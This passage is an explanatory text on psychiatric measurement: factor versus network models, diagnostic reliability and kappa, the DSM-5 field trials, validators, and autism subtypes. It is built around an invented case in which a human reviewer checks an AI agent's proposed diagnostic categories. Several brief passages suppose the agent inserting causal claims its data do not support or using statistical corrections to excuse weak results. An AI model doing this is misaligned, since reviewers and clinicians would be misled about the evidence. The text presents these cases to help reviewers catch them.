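The network therefore has three links of 0.33. Conversely, three links of 0.33 give correlations of 0.33 / (1 − 0.33), or 0.49, and these give a factor with three loadings of 0.7. Both models reproduce the correlations exactly, so no measure of fit can distinguish them, however many patients take part.

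A perfect fit is unimpressive here, because each model has three adjustable numbers for three correlations. A one-factor model becomes restrictive when there are more symptoms. Four symptoms have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model requires, for example, that r₁₂ × r₃₄ equal r₁₃ × r₂₄. A network with every possible link has no such restriction. For the agent's 40 questions, a one-factor model has to reproduce 780 correlations with 40 loadings. A full network has 780 links, so it would fit perfectly whatever the patients answered.

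If one factor produced the answers, every symptom would be linked to every other. *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp, 2016) proves that each link, which is a partial correlation, would be closer to zero than the ordinary correlation between the same two symptoms, and explains why it could never be exactly zero. By the paper's formula, if all 40 symptoms loaded 0.7 on the factor, each link would be only 0.025, compared with 0.33 for three symptoms.

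### Three explanations of the same answers

The Ising model has a similar equivalence, which a small example shows exactly. Suppose 1,200 people report whether they have insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration. Of these, 300 have all three symptoms, 300 have none, and 100 have each of the six other combinations, such as insomnia alone, or insomnia and fatigue without poor concentration.

A network could produce these numbers. With thresholds of zero and three links of 0.275, having all three symptoms and having none are each three times as likely as having any particular mixture.

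An unobserved condition could produce the same numbers. Suppose that half of the people have it, that it raises the chance of each symptom from 21% to 79%, and that the symptoms have no effect on one another. The expected counts are again 300, 300 and six counts of 100. A researcher could therefore use the same evidence to report either two hidden groups of people or a network without groups.

The same data could also result from how the study recruited people. For example, the three symptoms could be unrelated in a population of 2,400, with 300 people in each of the eight combinations. A study that recruits from hospital wards and from healthy volunteers might include everyone with all three symptoms or none, but only a third of those with one or two. That would give the same 1,200 people.

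Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, show that this holds far beyond three symptoms. Any Ising network has an equivalent model in which unobserved variables cause the symptoms, and another in which the symptoms jointly cause something that researchers have used to select people. The unobserved variables are continuous, unlike the hidden condition above. Kruis and Maris regard the three as one statistical model with three interpretations.

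In the invented case, selection could have weakened the correlations rather than created them, because everyone in the agent's data has a diagnosis and doctors make diagnoses partly by counting symptoms. As Marsman and colleagues point out, a person diagnosed with depression who lacks one of its symptoms is more likely to have the others.

### Where the equivalence ends

An equivalent model always exists, but it may make little sense. In the earlier chain, insomnia and poor concentration each correlate 0.7 with fatigue and 0.49 with each other. A single factor can reproduce these correlations only if fatigue loads 1.0 on it. The supposedly unobserved factor would then be fatigue itself, which the questionnaire already measures.

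Larger networks have the same problem. A factor model equivalent to a network of 40 symptoms may need nearly 40 unobserved variables, and so would explain very little. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) argues for reasons like this that equivalent models need not be equally plausible. Restrictions that are natural in one kind of model, such as missing links in a network, often have no clear meaning in the other.

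The same paper proposes a statistical test based on how ordinary and partial correlations are related. A one-factor model implies a nonzero link between every pair of symptoms, whereas a sparse network has no link between many pairs. The test can therefore favor either model over the other, but it can't distinguish a one-factor model from the fully connected network that reproduces the same correlations.

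The shape of the data sometimes helps too. Marsman and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with 20 symptoms, in a network where every pair of symptoms was linked equally strongly. When the links were weak, a factor model with a normally distributed factor fitted well. When the links were stronger, people tended to have either very few symptoms or very many, and that model failed. But Marsman and colleagues could improve the fit by letting the factor follow a mixture of two normal distributions. An agent could defend its claim about general distress in the same way, so the reviewer should ask it to specify the factor's distribution in advance.

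Comparisons of fit can also be unfair. *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling* applied both kinds of model to an adult intelligence test, and both generally fitted acceptably. The paper judged a direct comparison untenable because the networks were exploratory, while the factor models tested structures specified beforehand. If the agent searches thousands of networks and compares the best one with a single factor model, the search gives the network an advantage unrelated to the patients.

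### Whether networks replicate

In 2017, Forbes and colleagues reported that networks of psychiatric symptoms replicate poorly, and Borsboom and colleagues disputed this. The two groups disagree partly about what partial correlations measure. Forbes and colleagues argued in 2019 that a partial correlation removes whatever two symptoms share with the rest of the network, which in a large network leaves mostly error.

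Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, reply that partial correlations mathematically can't discard everything that symptoms share. If they did, answers produced by one factor would give a network with no links, but they give a network with every symptom linked to every other. Waldorp and Marsman also show that the ordinary covariances can be calculated from the full set of partial covariances, and vice versa, so no information is lost.

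They are right about the network as a whole, but a single link can still be hard to estimate. In the example where 40 symptoms load 0.7 on one factor, every link is 0.025. With 4,000 patients who give continuous ratings, the standard error of a link is about 0.016, so a conventional significance test would detect only about 270 of the 780 links. A second study of the same size would also detect about 270, but only about 95 of those would have been detected in the first study. Someone who compared the two diagrams would see a failed replication, even though both studies sampled the same population and their ordinary correlations would be very similar.

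The diagrams would also mislead by looking like sparse networks. Each would lack about two thirds of the links, even though a single factor had produced every answer. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual methods of estimating networks look for sparse ones, which a factor model generally does not predict. If the agent calls insomnia "central" because it has more links than other symptoms, the reviewer should ask how often it is central in new samples.

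### The general factor of psychopathology

Psychiatric symptoms almost always correlate positively with one another. In 2014, Caspi and colleagues proposed that a single general factor, "p", might explain this. They described p as a tendency to have psychiatric problems that persist and occur together. They wanted researchers to assume that causes and treatments relate to p unless there was evidence of a link to a specific disorder.

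van Bork, Epskamp and colleagues (2017), in *What is the p-factor of psychopathology?*, dispute the evidence. Caspi and colleagues had compared two models. One contained three correlated factors, for internalizing problems, externalizing problems and thought disorder, which is mathematically equivalent to placing a general factor above the three. In the other, called a bifactor model, each symptom loads directly on p and may also load on a specific factor that is unrelated to p.

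The bifactor model fitted slightly better. It scored 0.966 against 0.962 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, and 0.025 against 0.027 on a measure of error where 0 is perfect. Caspi and colleagues called it slightly more parsimonious, but van Bork and colleagues point out that it seems to be less parsimonious, since it had six more adjustable parameters.

This small advantage could come from the bifactor model's flexibility. A model with a general factor above the specific ones is a special case of a bifactor model, so the bifactor model can always fit at least as well. Van Bork and colleagues cite simulations in which common measures of fit tended to favor the bifactor model even when the data came from the other one. Yet the two models differ in meaning. If p lies above the other factors, it explains why internalizing and externalizing problems go together. In a bifactor model,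 "internalizing" means whatever internalizing symptoms still share after one removes p.

A general factor is also unsurprising because, mathematically, factor analysis will produce one at some level if all the correlations are positive, as it did with the embeddings of questionnaire items. Van Bork and colleagues compare p to the "health" of lakes. Clean water supports more kinds of life, and more life helps to keep the water clean, so measurements from many lakes correlate positively. Factor analysis would find a general factor of lake health, but biologists explain the correlations by how the water and the life in it affect each other.

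Overlapping definitions may explain some of the correlations between disorders. Depression and generalized anxiety disorder share insomnia, fatigue, poor concentration and agitation as criteria. In an analysis that van Bork and colleagues cite, the more symptoms two disorders shared, the more strongly they tended to correlate (a correlation of 0.62).

The correlations are not enough to establish that p exists, though it may still exist. Looking at general severity before claiming a specific link is still good advice, whatever causes the severity. A reviewer who had followed it would have had doubts about A, B and C from the start.

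### How HiTOP groups symptoms

HiTOP's dimensions also come from correlations. Researchers combine symptoms into narrow groups, and those groups into broader ones, until they reach a few broad dimensions called spectra.

*Reconstructing Psychopathology*, by Miriam Forbes and colleagues, is the largest recent attempt to do this from individual symptoms. They turned the symptoms in DSM-5 into 680 statements, and 14,762 people rated how true the statements had been of them over the previous 12 months. Participants could choose a shorter version of the survey. The statements appeared in random order, whereas earlier questionnaires often kept a disorder's symptoms together, which could have encouraged people to answer them alike.

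Forbes and colleagues used two clustering methods and kept the groups on which both agreed. They also divided the participants into a main sample of 11,762 and a hold-out sample of 3,000, and relied on results that appeared in both. *DSM Disorders Disappear in Statistical Clustering of Psychiatric Symptoms* summarizes their findings: 139 narrow syndromes and 81 symptoms that belonged to none of them, with 27 intermediate groups and eight spectra above. Forbes and colleagues called the single dimension at the top the "Big Everything" so that nobody would mistake it for a real entity.

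The DSM disorders whose symptoms did not group together included major depression, generalized anxiety disorder and posttraumatic stress disorder. For example, depressed mood and loss of pleasure formed one syndrome, while suicidal thoughts, guilt and self-criticism formed others. The sleep and appetite symptoms of depression belonged to different parts of the hierarchy.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that depression is one cause with nine effects, since such a cause should make the nine symptoms correlate more with one another than with symptoms of other disorders. But the result doesn't favor networks over factors in general, because a factor for each narrow syndrome and a network of closely linked symptoms would both produce these groups. The study relied on self-reports and did not distinguish insomnia due to anxiety from insomnia due to drug withdrawal. The statements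 also stayed close to the DSM's wording, so similar phrasing could have made some of them group together despite the random order.

### Changing one symptom

The most direct way to tell the explanations apart is to change one symptom and watch the others. Of the 1,200 people in the earlier example, 600 have fatigue. Suppose a treatment cures everyone's insomnia and does nothing else directly. If the symptoms form the network described earlier and its links are causal in both directions, the number with fatigue should fall to 400, because someone without insomnia has a one in three chance of fatigue. The number will stay at 600 if a hidden condition causes each symptom separately, or if the correlations came only from how the study recruited people.

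Marsman and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment because the Ising equation alone doesn't determine what will happen when someone intervenes. Physicists can treat the links in a magnet as causal because they have a theory of magnetism. In psychiatry, the justification has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of patients or experiments on single symptoms. Romeijn and Williamson (2018), in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, also use interventions to settle what the statistics of unobserved variables leave open.

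Either result of the experiment could be ambiguous. If fatigue did not improve, a network in which fatigue causes insomnia but not the reverse could still be right. If fatigue did improve, a factor model could still be right, because better sleep might have lowered general distress, which then reduced fatigue. Marsman and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the models if symptoms can affect the factor in this way. Real treatments also rarely target a single symptom. Fried expects treatments for sleep problems to help people with both mood and anxiety disorders, which fits a network model, but a therapist who treats insomnia usually addresses worry as well.

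Researchers can sometimes test a factor without an experiment. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* uses the fact that anything that affects symptoms only through a factor must change them in proportion to their loadings. Suppose low mood loads 0.8 on distress and loss of appetite loads 0.4. If unemployment affects both only by causing distress, it should change mood twice as much as appetite. If it changes them equally, distress can't be the whole explanation. One version of the test needs only two symptoms if the outside variable has at least three levels, such as full-time work, part-time work and unemployment. A failed test is evidence that the variable doesn't affect the symptoms only through the factor, but it doesn't show that the symptoms cause one another.

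### Following the same patients over time

The agent has answers from only one occasion, which is a serious limitation. *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (2020) considers two factors, such as depression and anxiety, at least one of which affects the other over time. Once this process reaches equilibrium, a single survey will show only one factor. Finding one factor in a single survey is therefore not good evidence for a single cause, although finding several is evidence against it.

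Repeated measurements allow researchers to ask whether a change in one symptom comes before a change in another. A common model is

xₜ = Bxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where xₜ is the list of a patient's symptom scores on day t, and εₜ is the part that the previous day's scores don't predict. Each number in the table B shows how much one symptom predicts another, or itself, a day later. If last night's insomnia predicts poor concentration tomorrow, but poor concentration doesn't predict insomnia, the model gives a direction that a single survey can't.

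Even so, one symptom can precede another without causing it. An argument at home might raise a patient's distress, which disturbs sleep that night and concentration the next day. Insomnia would then predict poor concentration without causing it. Kistermann and colleagues note that observations alone generally do not determine a unique causal structure, and that some methods for repeated measurements return several solutions for the same data.

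Recent work has tried to identify causes within individual patients. GIMME, a method that Kistermann and colleagues describe, looks for links that most people share and then adds links for each person. *Complex Dynamics in Psychological Data* (2025) combines machine learning with PCMCI+, an algorithm that searches repeated measurements for causal links between symptoms. Repeated measurements are a better basis for causal claims than a single questionnaire, and person-specific links allow for the possibility that insomnia drives one patient's illness but not another's. However, PCMCI+ assumes that the data include every common cause of the variables, so it can't rule out general distress as an unmeasured common cause.

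Researchers can combine the two models. Kistermann and colleagues describe models with both a factor and direct links among the symptoms. For instance, distress could disturb a patient's sleep and mood, while lack of sleep also causes fatigue directly. A combined model is probably more realistic than a pure factor or network model, but it is also more flexible, so it is even more important to specify its predictions in advance.

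### A prediction for the invented case

The agent's 4,000 patients each answered 40 questions once. Their answers don't show whether distress causes the symptoms or the symptoms cause one another. If the agent draws an arrow from distress to insomnia, or from insomnia to fatigue, it has added a causal claim that isn't in the data. The reviewer should ask where the claim came from, since the language model's training text certainly included the claim that poor sleep causes fatigue.

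The reviewer then asks for a prediction on which the two readings differ. Ten of the 40 questions are about sleep, so a trial of a sleep treatment is a natural choice. The trial would randomly assign 600 new patients with insomnia, half to a program that changes only sleep habits and half to a health course with the same amount of therapist time. After three months, all of them would answer the 40 questions again.

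Before the trial, the agent fits both models to its existing data and calculates what each implies if the program removes three sleep symptoms per patient. Suppose the factor model, with no effect of sleep on distress, implies no change in the other 30 symptoms, while the network model implies two fewer per patient. If patients' counts of those 30 symptoms have a standard deviation of six, the trial can estimate the difference to within about plus or minus one symptom, so it is large enough to distinguish zero from two.

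| Result for the other 30 symptoms | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| No difference between the groups, although sleep improved | The network's prediction fails; general distress remains possible |
| About two fewer symptoms, mainly fatigue and poor concentration | The claim that distress alone links the symptoms fails; a network remains possible |
| About two fewer symptoms, with each falling in proportion to its loading | Undecided: better sleep may have lowered distress, or a fully connected network may have spread the improvement |
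| Sleep did not improve | The trial did not test either model |

Weekly symptom ratings would help when the choice between a factor model and a network model is undecided. If fatigue improves within days of better sleep but low mood improves only weeks later, a single factor that acts on every symptom at once becomes less likely.

The agent can avoid the trial by giving up the causal claim. The reviewer then changes "general distress causes the 40 symptoms" on the claim sheet to "one score summarizes how many of the 40 symptoms a patient has". The score might still help psychiatrists choose a treatment, whichever model is right, but the agent would have to show that it helps more than the severity scores they already use.

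## Testing the category on patients: reliability and outside evidence

The agent drops its causal claim and submits a third claim sheet, which concerns the pattern of a patient's symptoms instead of their number. It proposes one category, group A, for patients who report more sleep symptoms than expected from their total score. About half of the 4,000 patients qualify. Group A replaces the old category A, which was mostly mild illness. The agent claims that patients in group A respond better to the antidepressant drug 1 than to the antidepressant drug 2, and that other patients do not respond better to drug 1.

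The reviewer needs new patients to test whether the same person is placed in the same group twice, and whether group membership is associated with anything besides the answers that define it. The existing data can't settle either question, because each patient answered only once and doctors did not assign past treatments at random.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two clinicians independently assess the same 100 patients for a disorder. They agree on 80 of them, which sounds good, and each gives the diagnosis to 20 patients. If each had picked 20 patients at random, they would both diagnose a given patient with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and both rule out the disorder with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. They would therefore agree on 68 patients by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

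(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The counts behind this figure are less reassuring than "80% agreement". Both clinicians diagnosed the disorder in 10 patients, neither did in 70, and each diagnosed it in 10 patients whom the other did not. The second clinician therefore made the diagnosis in 50% of the patients the first had diagnosed (10 of 20) and in 12.5% of the rest (10 of 80). The difference is 37.5 percentage points, which equals kappa, as it always does when both clinicians make the diagnosis equally often.

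Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two clinicians each gave the diagnosis to half of the patients, chance agreement would be 50%, so raw agreement of 80% would give a kappa of 0.60. When a disorder is rare, raw agreement is almost no evidence of reliability, because two clinicians who each gave the diagnosis to five random patients out of 100 would still agree on about 90 of them.

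Kappa also depends on how researchers collect the ratings. Two clinicians who interview a patient separately, as they would in practice, may disagree because the patient told them different things. Having both watch the same recorded interview removes that source of disagreement, which can raise kappa. Researchers can also raise kappa by testing only people with unmistakable symptoms and people with none, which leaves out the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

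An AI proposal can look perfectly reliable for a similar reason. A computer assigns patients to group A by a fixed rule, so the same answers always produce the same group, and kappa is 1. This kappa doesn't measure whether patients would give the same answers again. The reviewer therefore has 200 new patients answer the 40 questions twice, a week apart. In this invented test, half are in group A each time, and 160 of the 200 stay in the same group. Agreement is 80%, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60.

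### The DSM-5 field trials

The American Psychiatric Association tested the reliability of its draft diagnoses at 11 hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada before it published DSM-5. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke and colleagues, 2013) reports that the trials enrolled 2,246 patients, and that more than 86% of them had two diagnostic interviews, each with a different clinician. The interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart, long enough to treat them as independent but too short for many patients to recover or fall ill. The 279 clinicians had only the kind of training that any clinician could get after publication.

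To estimate kappa precisely for a rare disorder that affects 5% of a clinic's patients, the team would have needed about 560 randomly chosen patients, of whom 28 would have the disorder. It instead sampled extra patients with the diagnoses it wanted to test and corrected for this in the analysis.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way, without knowing earlier diagnoses, and then completed a symptom checklist on a computer. The table gives some of the kappas, combined across sites where more than one site tested the diagnosis.

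| Diagnosis | Kappa | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | 0.66 and 0.72 |
| Posttraumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 0.61 | 0.45 and 0.71 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 |
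| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | one site |
| Major depression in adults | 0.28 | 0.13 and 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder in adults | 0.00 | −0.04 and 0.19 |

The figures for major depression and generalized anxiety matter most for the agent's proposal, since its patients have depression or an anxiety disorder. If 30% of a clinic's patients were diagnosed with major depression, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that a second clinician confirmed only about half of those diagnoses and also diagnosed depression in 22% of the patients the first clinician had judged not depressed.

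The criteria for depression had not changed since the previous edition, so new wording can't explain the result. Regier and colleagues point instead to how varied these patients are and how many have several disorders at once. Earlier trials had often excluded such patients. For example, one clinician might diagnose a traumatized veteran with posttraumatic stress disorder, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalized anxiety, while another decides that posttraumatic stress disorder accounts for all the symptoms. The two clinicians would agree on posttraumatic stress disorder but disagree on the other three diagnoses.

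Testing a new category at only one site can be misleading, because reliability can differ between sites. Bipolar I disorder had a kappa of 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, so a test at the Mayo Clinic alone would have made the category seem ready for use.

### What counts as good agreement

The results continued a dispute about how reliable a diagnosis should be. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) traces how the standards changed. In the 1970s, Robert Spitzer, who later led the work on DSM-III, and the statistician Joseph Fleiss considered only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory. The DSM-5 team called 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and 0.60 to 0.79 "very good". Most of the "very good" diagnoses in the table would not meet the 1970s standard.

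Before the results came out, members of the DSM-5 team had argued that psychiatry should not expect more agreement than the rest of medicine achieves. When doctors independently examined the same patients, kappas were 0.36 to 0.60 for judging anemia from the lining of the eyelid, about 0.4 for skin infections and at most 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations. The team thought 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable for a psychiatric diagnosis. Veterans of the DSM-III trials objected that clinicians in those trials had reached much higher agreement, and that the researchers who studied skin infections had called the agreement in their own study poor. The DSM-5 team answered that clinicians in the DSM-III trials could choose which patients to assess, that many of the samples were tiny, and that it had meant the lower range mainly for rare disorders.

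The criticism of the DSM-III trials is fair, so their high figures are a doubtful benchmark. But the defense based on rarity doesn't apply to major depression, which 19% to 37% of patients had at the four adult sites that tested it. The comparison with medicine is also less reassuring because a doctor who suspects anemia can order a blood test.

Structured interviews can make diagnoses more reliable. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports a kappa of 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalized anxiety disorder among 60 people who were interviewed twice. The questions in these interviews are fixed, so much of the disagreement in ordinary practice probably comes from what clinicians ask and how they weigh the answers. The sample was small, though, and these were lifetime diagnoses.

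Doctors can disagree about a diagnosis even when differences in interviewing are removed. Boberg and colleagues gave 1,038 doctors in 19 countries written descriptions of patients, so everyone who assessed a case had the same information. Each doctor received two of nine cases and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses. Two doctors assessing the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for many raters who each assess only some of the cases, was 0.48. Psychiatrists did not agree significantly more than doctors still in training, and years of experience made no significant difference.

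Doctors disagreed more about some cases than others. For bipolar disorder, 94% chose the diagnosis the researchers intended. In one of the schizophrenia cases, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues suggest that doctors focused on a striking feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms that should have decided the diagnosis. The researchers had not told the doctors to work through the official criteria, so the result reflects the doctors' diagnostic habits more than the criteria themselves. This gives the reviewer a reason to test group A with the clinicians who would use it, and to look at which patients they disagree about as well as how often.

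### How unreliability weakens every later result

*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, calls reliability the first test of validity. There is a mathematical reason for this. If errors are random, the correlation one observes between two measures is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

For a diagnosis, the "true" correlation is the one researchers would find if they used the average verdict of a very large panel of clinicians instead of one clinician's verdict. Suppose the true correlation between major depression and a blood marker is 0.50, and a laboratory measures the marker perfectly. With a kappa of 0.28, one clinician's diagnosis would correlate with the marker at only 0.50 × √0.28, or 0.26. The shared variance would drop from 25% to 7%, and researchers would need about 3.6 times as many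 patients to detect the link. With a kappa of 0.67, as for posttraumatic stress disorder, the correlation would be 0.41.

Helena Kraemer, a statistician who helped design the field trials, told Psychiatric News that finding good treatments and risk factors depends on the diagnosis. The formula quantifies this dependence. Some of psychiatry's searches for biological markers may have failed partly because the diagnoses were so unreliable, though the formula can't show that any particular marker exists.

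Researchers can reduce the noise by averaging several assessments. Averaging two independent assessments with a kappa of 0.28 gives a combined reliability of 2 × 0.28 / (1 + 0.28), or 0.44, and averaging three gives 0.54. But few clinics can afford three diagnostic interviews per patient.

Reviewers should also watch for agents that use the correction formula to excuse a weak result. An agent whose category correlates 0.10 with an outcome could blame unreliable diagnosis and claim that the true correlation is much higher. With a kappa of 0.60, however, the correction would raise 0.10 only to 0.13. The agent should have to report the measured kappa and both the uncorrected and corrected correlations, because clinicians will have to work with the category as they assign it in practice.

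### Language models as raters

If clinicians disagree so much, a language model might do the rating instead. A 2026 study led by Germany's Central Institute of Mental Health compared ten language models with 108 clinicians from three psychiatric clinics. According to idw's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment*, the raters judged 100 features of a patient's mental state, such as kinds of delusion or disturbances of mood, in three simulated interviews, one each for depression, mania and schizophrenia. The clinicians had the video, but the models had only a transcript.

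The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 68% for the clinicians. Most of those clinicians were early in their careers, so the result does not show how the models compare with experienced psychiatrists. The four-point difference is also based on only three interviews, none of them with a real patient. With three different interviews, the clinicians could easily have scored higher than the models.

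Clinicians tended to decide whether a feature was present even when they had too little information, while the language model more often marked it as impossible to assess. This happened especially with signs that a person has to see, such as a patient's expression or movements. The researchers also simulated using a model to settle disagreements between two clinicians, which gave more accurate results than picking one of the two at random. A third clinician would have been a more useful comparison, because random choice is easy to beat.

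A model could help to rate patients in a test of group A, but high agreement between models would be weak evidence if the models were trained on the same text. The reviewer should compare a model's ratings with those of clinicians who interviewed the patients separately. Neither the model nor the clinicians should be told which group a patient belongs to or which result would support the agent's proposal.

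### Evidence from outside the symptoms

Besides checking that membership is reliable, the reviewer needs to know what else is true of the people in the group. *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories* (Solomon, 2022) traces the history of this idea from Robins and Guze, who in 1970 listed five "phases" of evidence for a diagnosis: clinical description, laboratory studies, separation from other disorders, follow-up of patients over time, and studies of their families. No laboratory study could diagnose a psychiatric illness at the time, so in practice they relied on the other four.

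Robins and Guze used this method to argue that patients diagnosed with schizophrenia who recovered well did not have schizophrenia. Patients with a poor outlook more often had relatives with schizophrenia, and those with a good outlook more often had relatives with mood disorders. But the predicted outcome was wrong for some patients in each group, and each group had some relatives with the disorder more common in the other group's families. Robins and Guze expected better criteria to remove this overlap.

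Kenneth Kendler extended the list to eight kinds of evidence in 1980 and may have been the first to call them validators. The additions included events that set off the illness, response to treatment, and whether patients keep the same diagnosis over time. Kendler also made clear that a validator has to add information beyond the criteria. If group A is defined by poor sleep, finding that its members have long complained of sleeping badly nearly repeats the definition, while finding that their parents had a particular illness would add something new.

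The committee that oversees changes to the DSM now uses 11 validators and marks six as high priority. The examples in the table are Solomon's.

| Validator | High priority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence in families | Yes | Close relatives of people with schizophrenia have a higher risk of it |
| Social, demographic and cultural factors | No | Eating disorders are most common in adolescent girls and women |
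| Environmental risk factors | No | Trauma typically comes before posttraumatic stress disorder |
| Earlier psychiatric problems | No | Long-lasting mild depression raises the risk of major depression |
| Thinking, emotion and personality, apart from the criteria | No | People with major depression often score high on neuroticism |
| Biological markers | Yes | A single gene causes Huntington's disease, which can lead to a neurocognitive disorder |
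| Other disorders in the same patients | No | Autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder often occur together |
| Degree or kind of impairment | Yes | Schizophrenia usually impairs most areas of life |
| Stability of the diagnosis | Yes | Schizophrenia rarely turns into bipolar disorder |
| Course of the illness | Yes | Bipolar disorder typically comes and goes |
| Response to treatment | Yes | Lithium works for bipolar disorder |

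Response to treatment is weaker evidence for most diagnoses than it is in the lithium example. The most common antidepressants help some people with depression, anxiety, social phobia or bulimia, so a patient's improvement on them is weak evidence for any one of these disorders over the others. The agent's claim is more specific because it concerns how the effects of two drugs differ in two groups.

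### When validators disagree

Solomon's examples contain a conflict. Patients' diagnoses rarely change between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which suggests that these are separate illnesses, but the two share much of their genetic risk. Kendler ran into the same difficulty. In 1980 Kendler argued from "the bulk of the evidence" that simple delusional disorder was not a mild form of schizophrenia, although some of the evidence on families and treatment pointed the other way. By 1990 Kendler doubted that this approach would always work. Family studies supported a narrow definition of schizotypal personality disorder, while patients' symptoms supported a broader one, and counting up the evidence again would not settle which to use.

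Scoring each validator would not remove the problem. Suppose one way of dividing patients gets 8 out of 10 for family history and 3 for treatment response, and another gets 4 and 6. With equal weights, the first division wins 11 to 10. If treatment response counts double, the second wins 16 to 14 on the same data.

Solomon finds no published justification for the committee's choice of high-priority validators, and no statement of how much more they should count. The exception is response to treatment, because there are independent reasons to trust evidence from an intervention more than evidence from observation. A formal method of combining validators would at least treat all proposals alike, but that would not make its weights correct, because, as Solomon notes, the choice of method is partly a convention.

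Some researchers would aim for usefulness instead, but Solomon replies that different kinds of usefulness can conflict. A broad definition of autism gives more children access to extra help at school, but it may also make the causes of autism harder to discover because the group becomes more mixed. An administrator who wants to cut spending would prefer a narrow definition. Solomon wants committees to consider these effects openly alongside the validators, and sometimes to give them more weight. Solomon coins "utilitators" for the wider list, but would still keep validators separate because a category's benefits to patients are not evidence that it is correct.

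Solomon admits that there is no formula for weighing kinds of usefulness either, but a stated reason is easier to check than an unexplained judgment about the bulk of the evidence. If a committee writes that it widened a category to get more children into special education, a later committee can check whether that happened. For group A, most of the weighting follows from the claim sheet. The agent says there that the category helps to choose a drug, so evidence on treatment comes first, and an impressive family study could not make up for a failed trial.

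### Four classes of autism

A recent study of autism shows how much outside evidence researchers can gather for a computer-generated category. *Decomposition of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism reveals underlying genetic programs* (Litman, Sauerwald and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 239 features of 5,392 autistic children aged 4 to 18. The features came mostly from parents' answers about social communication, repetitive behavior, other behavioral problems and the ages at which children reached milestones such as walking.

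The researchers used a mixture model, which assumes that each class has its own typical pattern of features and calculates each child's probability of belonging to each class. They settled on four:

- "Social/behavioral" (1,976 children) had marked autistic traits along with attention problems, anxiety and disruptive behavior, but no developmental delays.
- "Mixed ASD with DD" (1,002) had developmental delays and a varied mix of autistic traits, with less anxiety and depression.
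- "Moderate challenges" (1,860) had fewer difficulties than other autistic children in every area.
- "Broadly affected" (554) had more difficulties in every area.

Litman and colleagues then looked at medical diagnoses that the model had not used. These fitted the classes well. Language delay, intellectual disability and motor disorders were especially common in the class with developmental delays, and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) was especially common in the Social/behavioral class. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is not fully independent, since a child whose parent reports attention problems on a questionnaire is also likely to have an ADHD diagnosis.

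The researchers also tested the classes on 861 children whom trained clinicians had assessed in a separate study. They used the 108 features available for both samples to compare how the four classes differed across seven areas of difficulty. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.93, higher than in any comparison using shuffled data. So the pattern does not depend on one group of families or on parents' reports alone.

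The genetic evidence is the most persuasive, because genes played no part in forming the classes. Children in the Broadly affected class had the highest rate of damaging mutations that neither parent carried. Only the class with developmental delays had a significant excess of rare damaging inherited variants. Both classes include many children with intellectual disability, so a researcher who grouped children by disability alone might have missed this difference. The Social/behavioral class had raised scores for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and depression on a measure that adds up the small effects of many common genetic variants.

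The timing of gene activity differed too. In the class with developmental delays, mutations tended to affect genes that are most active in the brain before and shortly after birth. In the Social/behavioral class, they tended to affect genes that become more active later. This later timing fits with the fact that children in that class reached early milestones at nearly the usual ages and were diagnosed with autism later.

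This is a much stronger case than the failed biotypes of depression, but it has weaknesses. No single statistic favored four classes, and Litman and colleagues combined several measures of fit with clinicians' views on which solution was easiest to interpret. Two of the classes, Moderate challenges and Broadly affected, are lower or higher on everything, as one would expect from dividing a scale of severity into ranges. A comparison with shuffled data can't rule out smooth variation among the children.

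Some of the genetic results are also fragile. The analysis of rare mutations included only 145 children from the Broadly affected class. Litman and colleagues marked differences as significant even at a false discovery rate of up to 10%, at which about one in ten such findings may be false. None of the classes had a significantly raised genetic score for autism itself. Since researchers already knew that damaging new mutations are linked to intellectual disability, a stricter test would be whether a child's class still helps to predict such mutations when the child's developmental delays are known in detail.

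Litman and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether patients in different classes respond differently to treatment. The classes may be very useful to geneticists before they can guide the choice of therapy.

### Genes shared by 14 disorders

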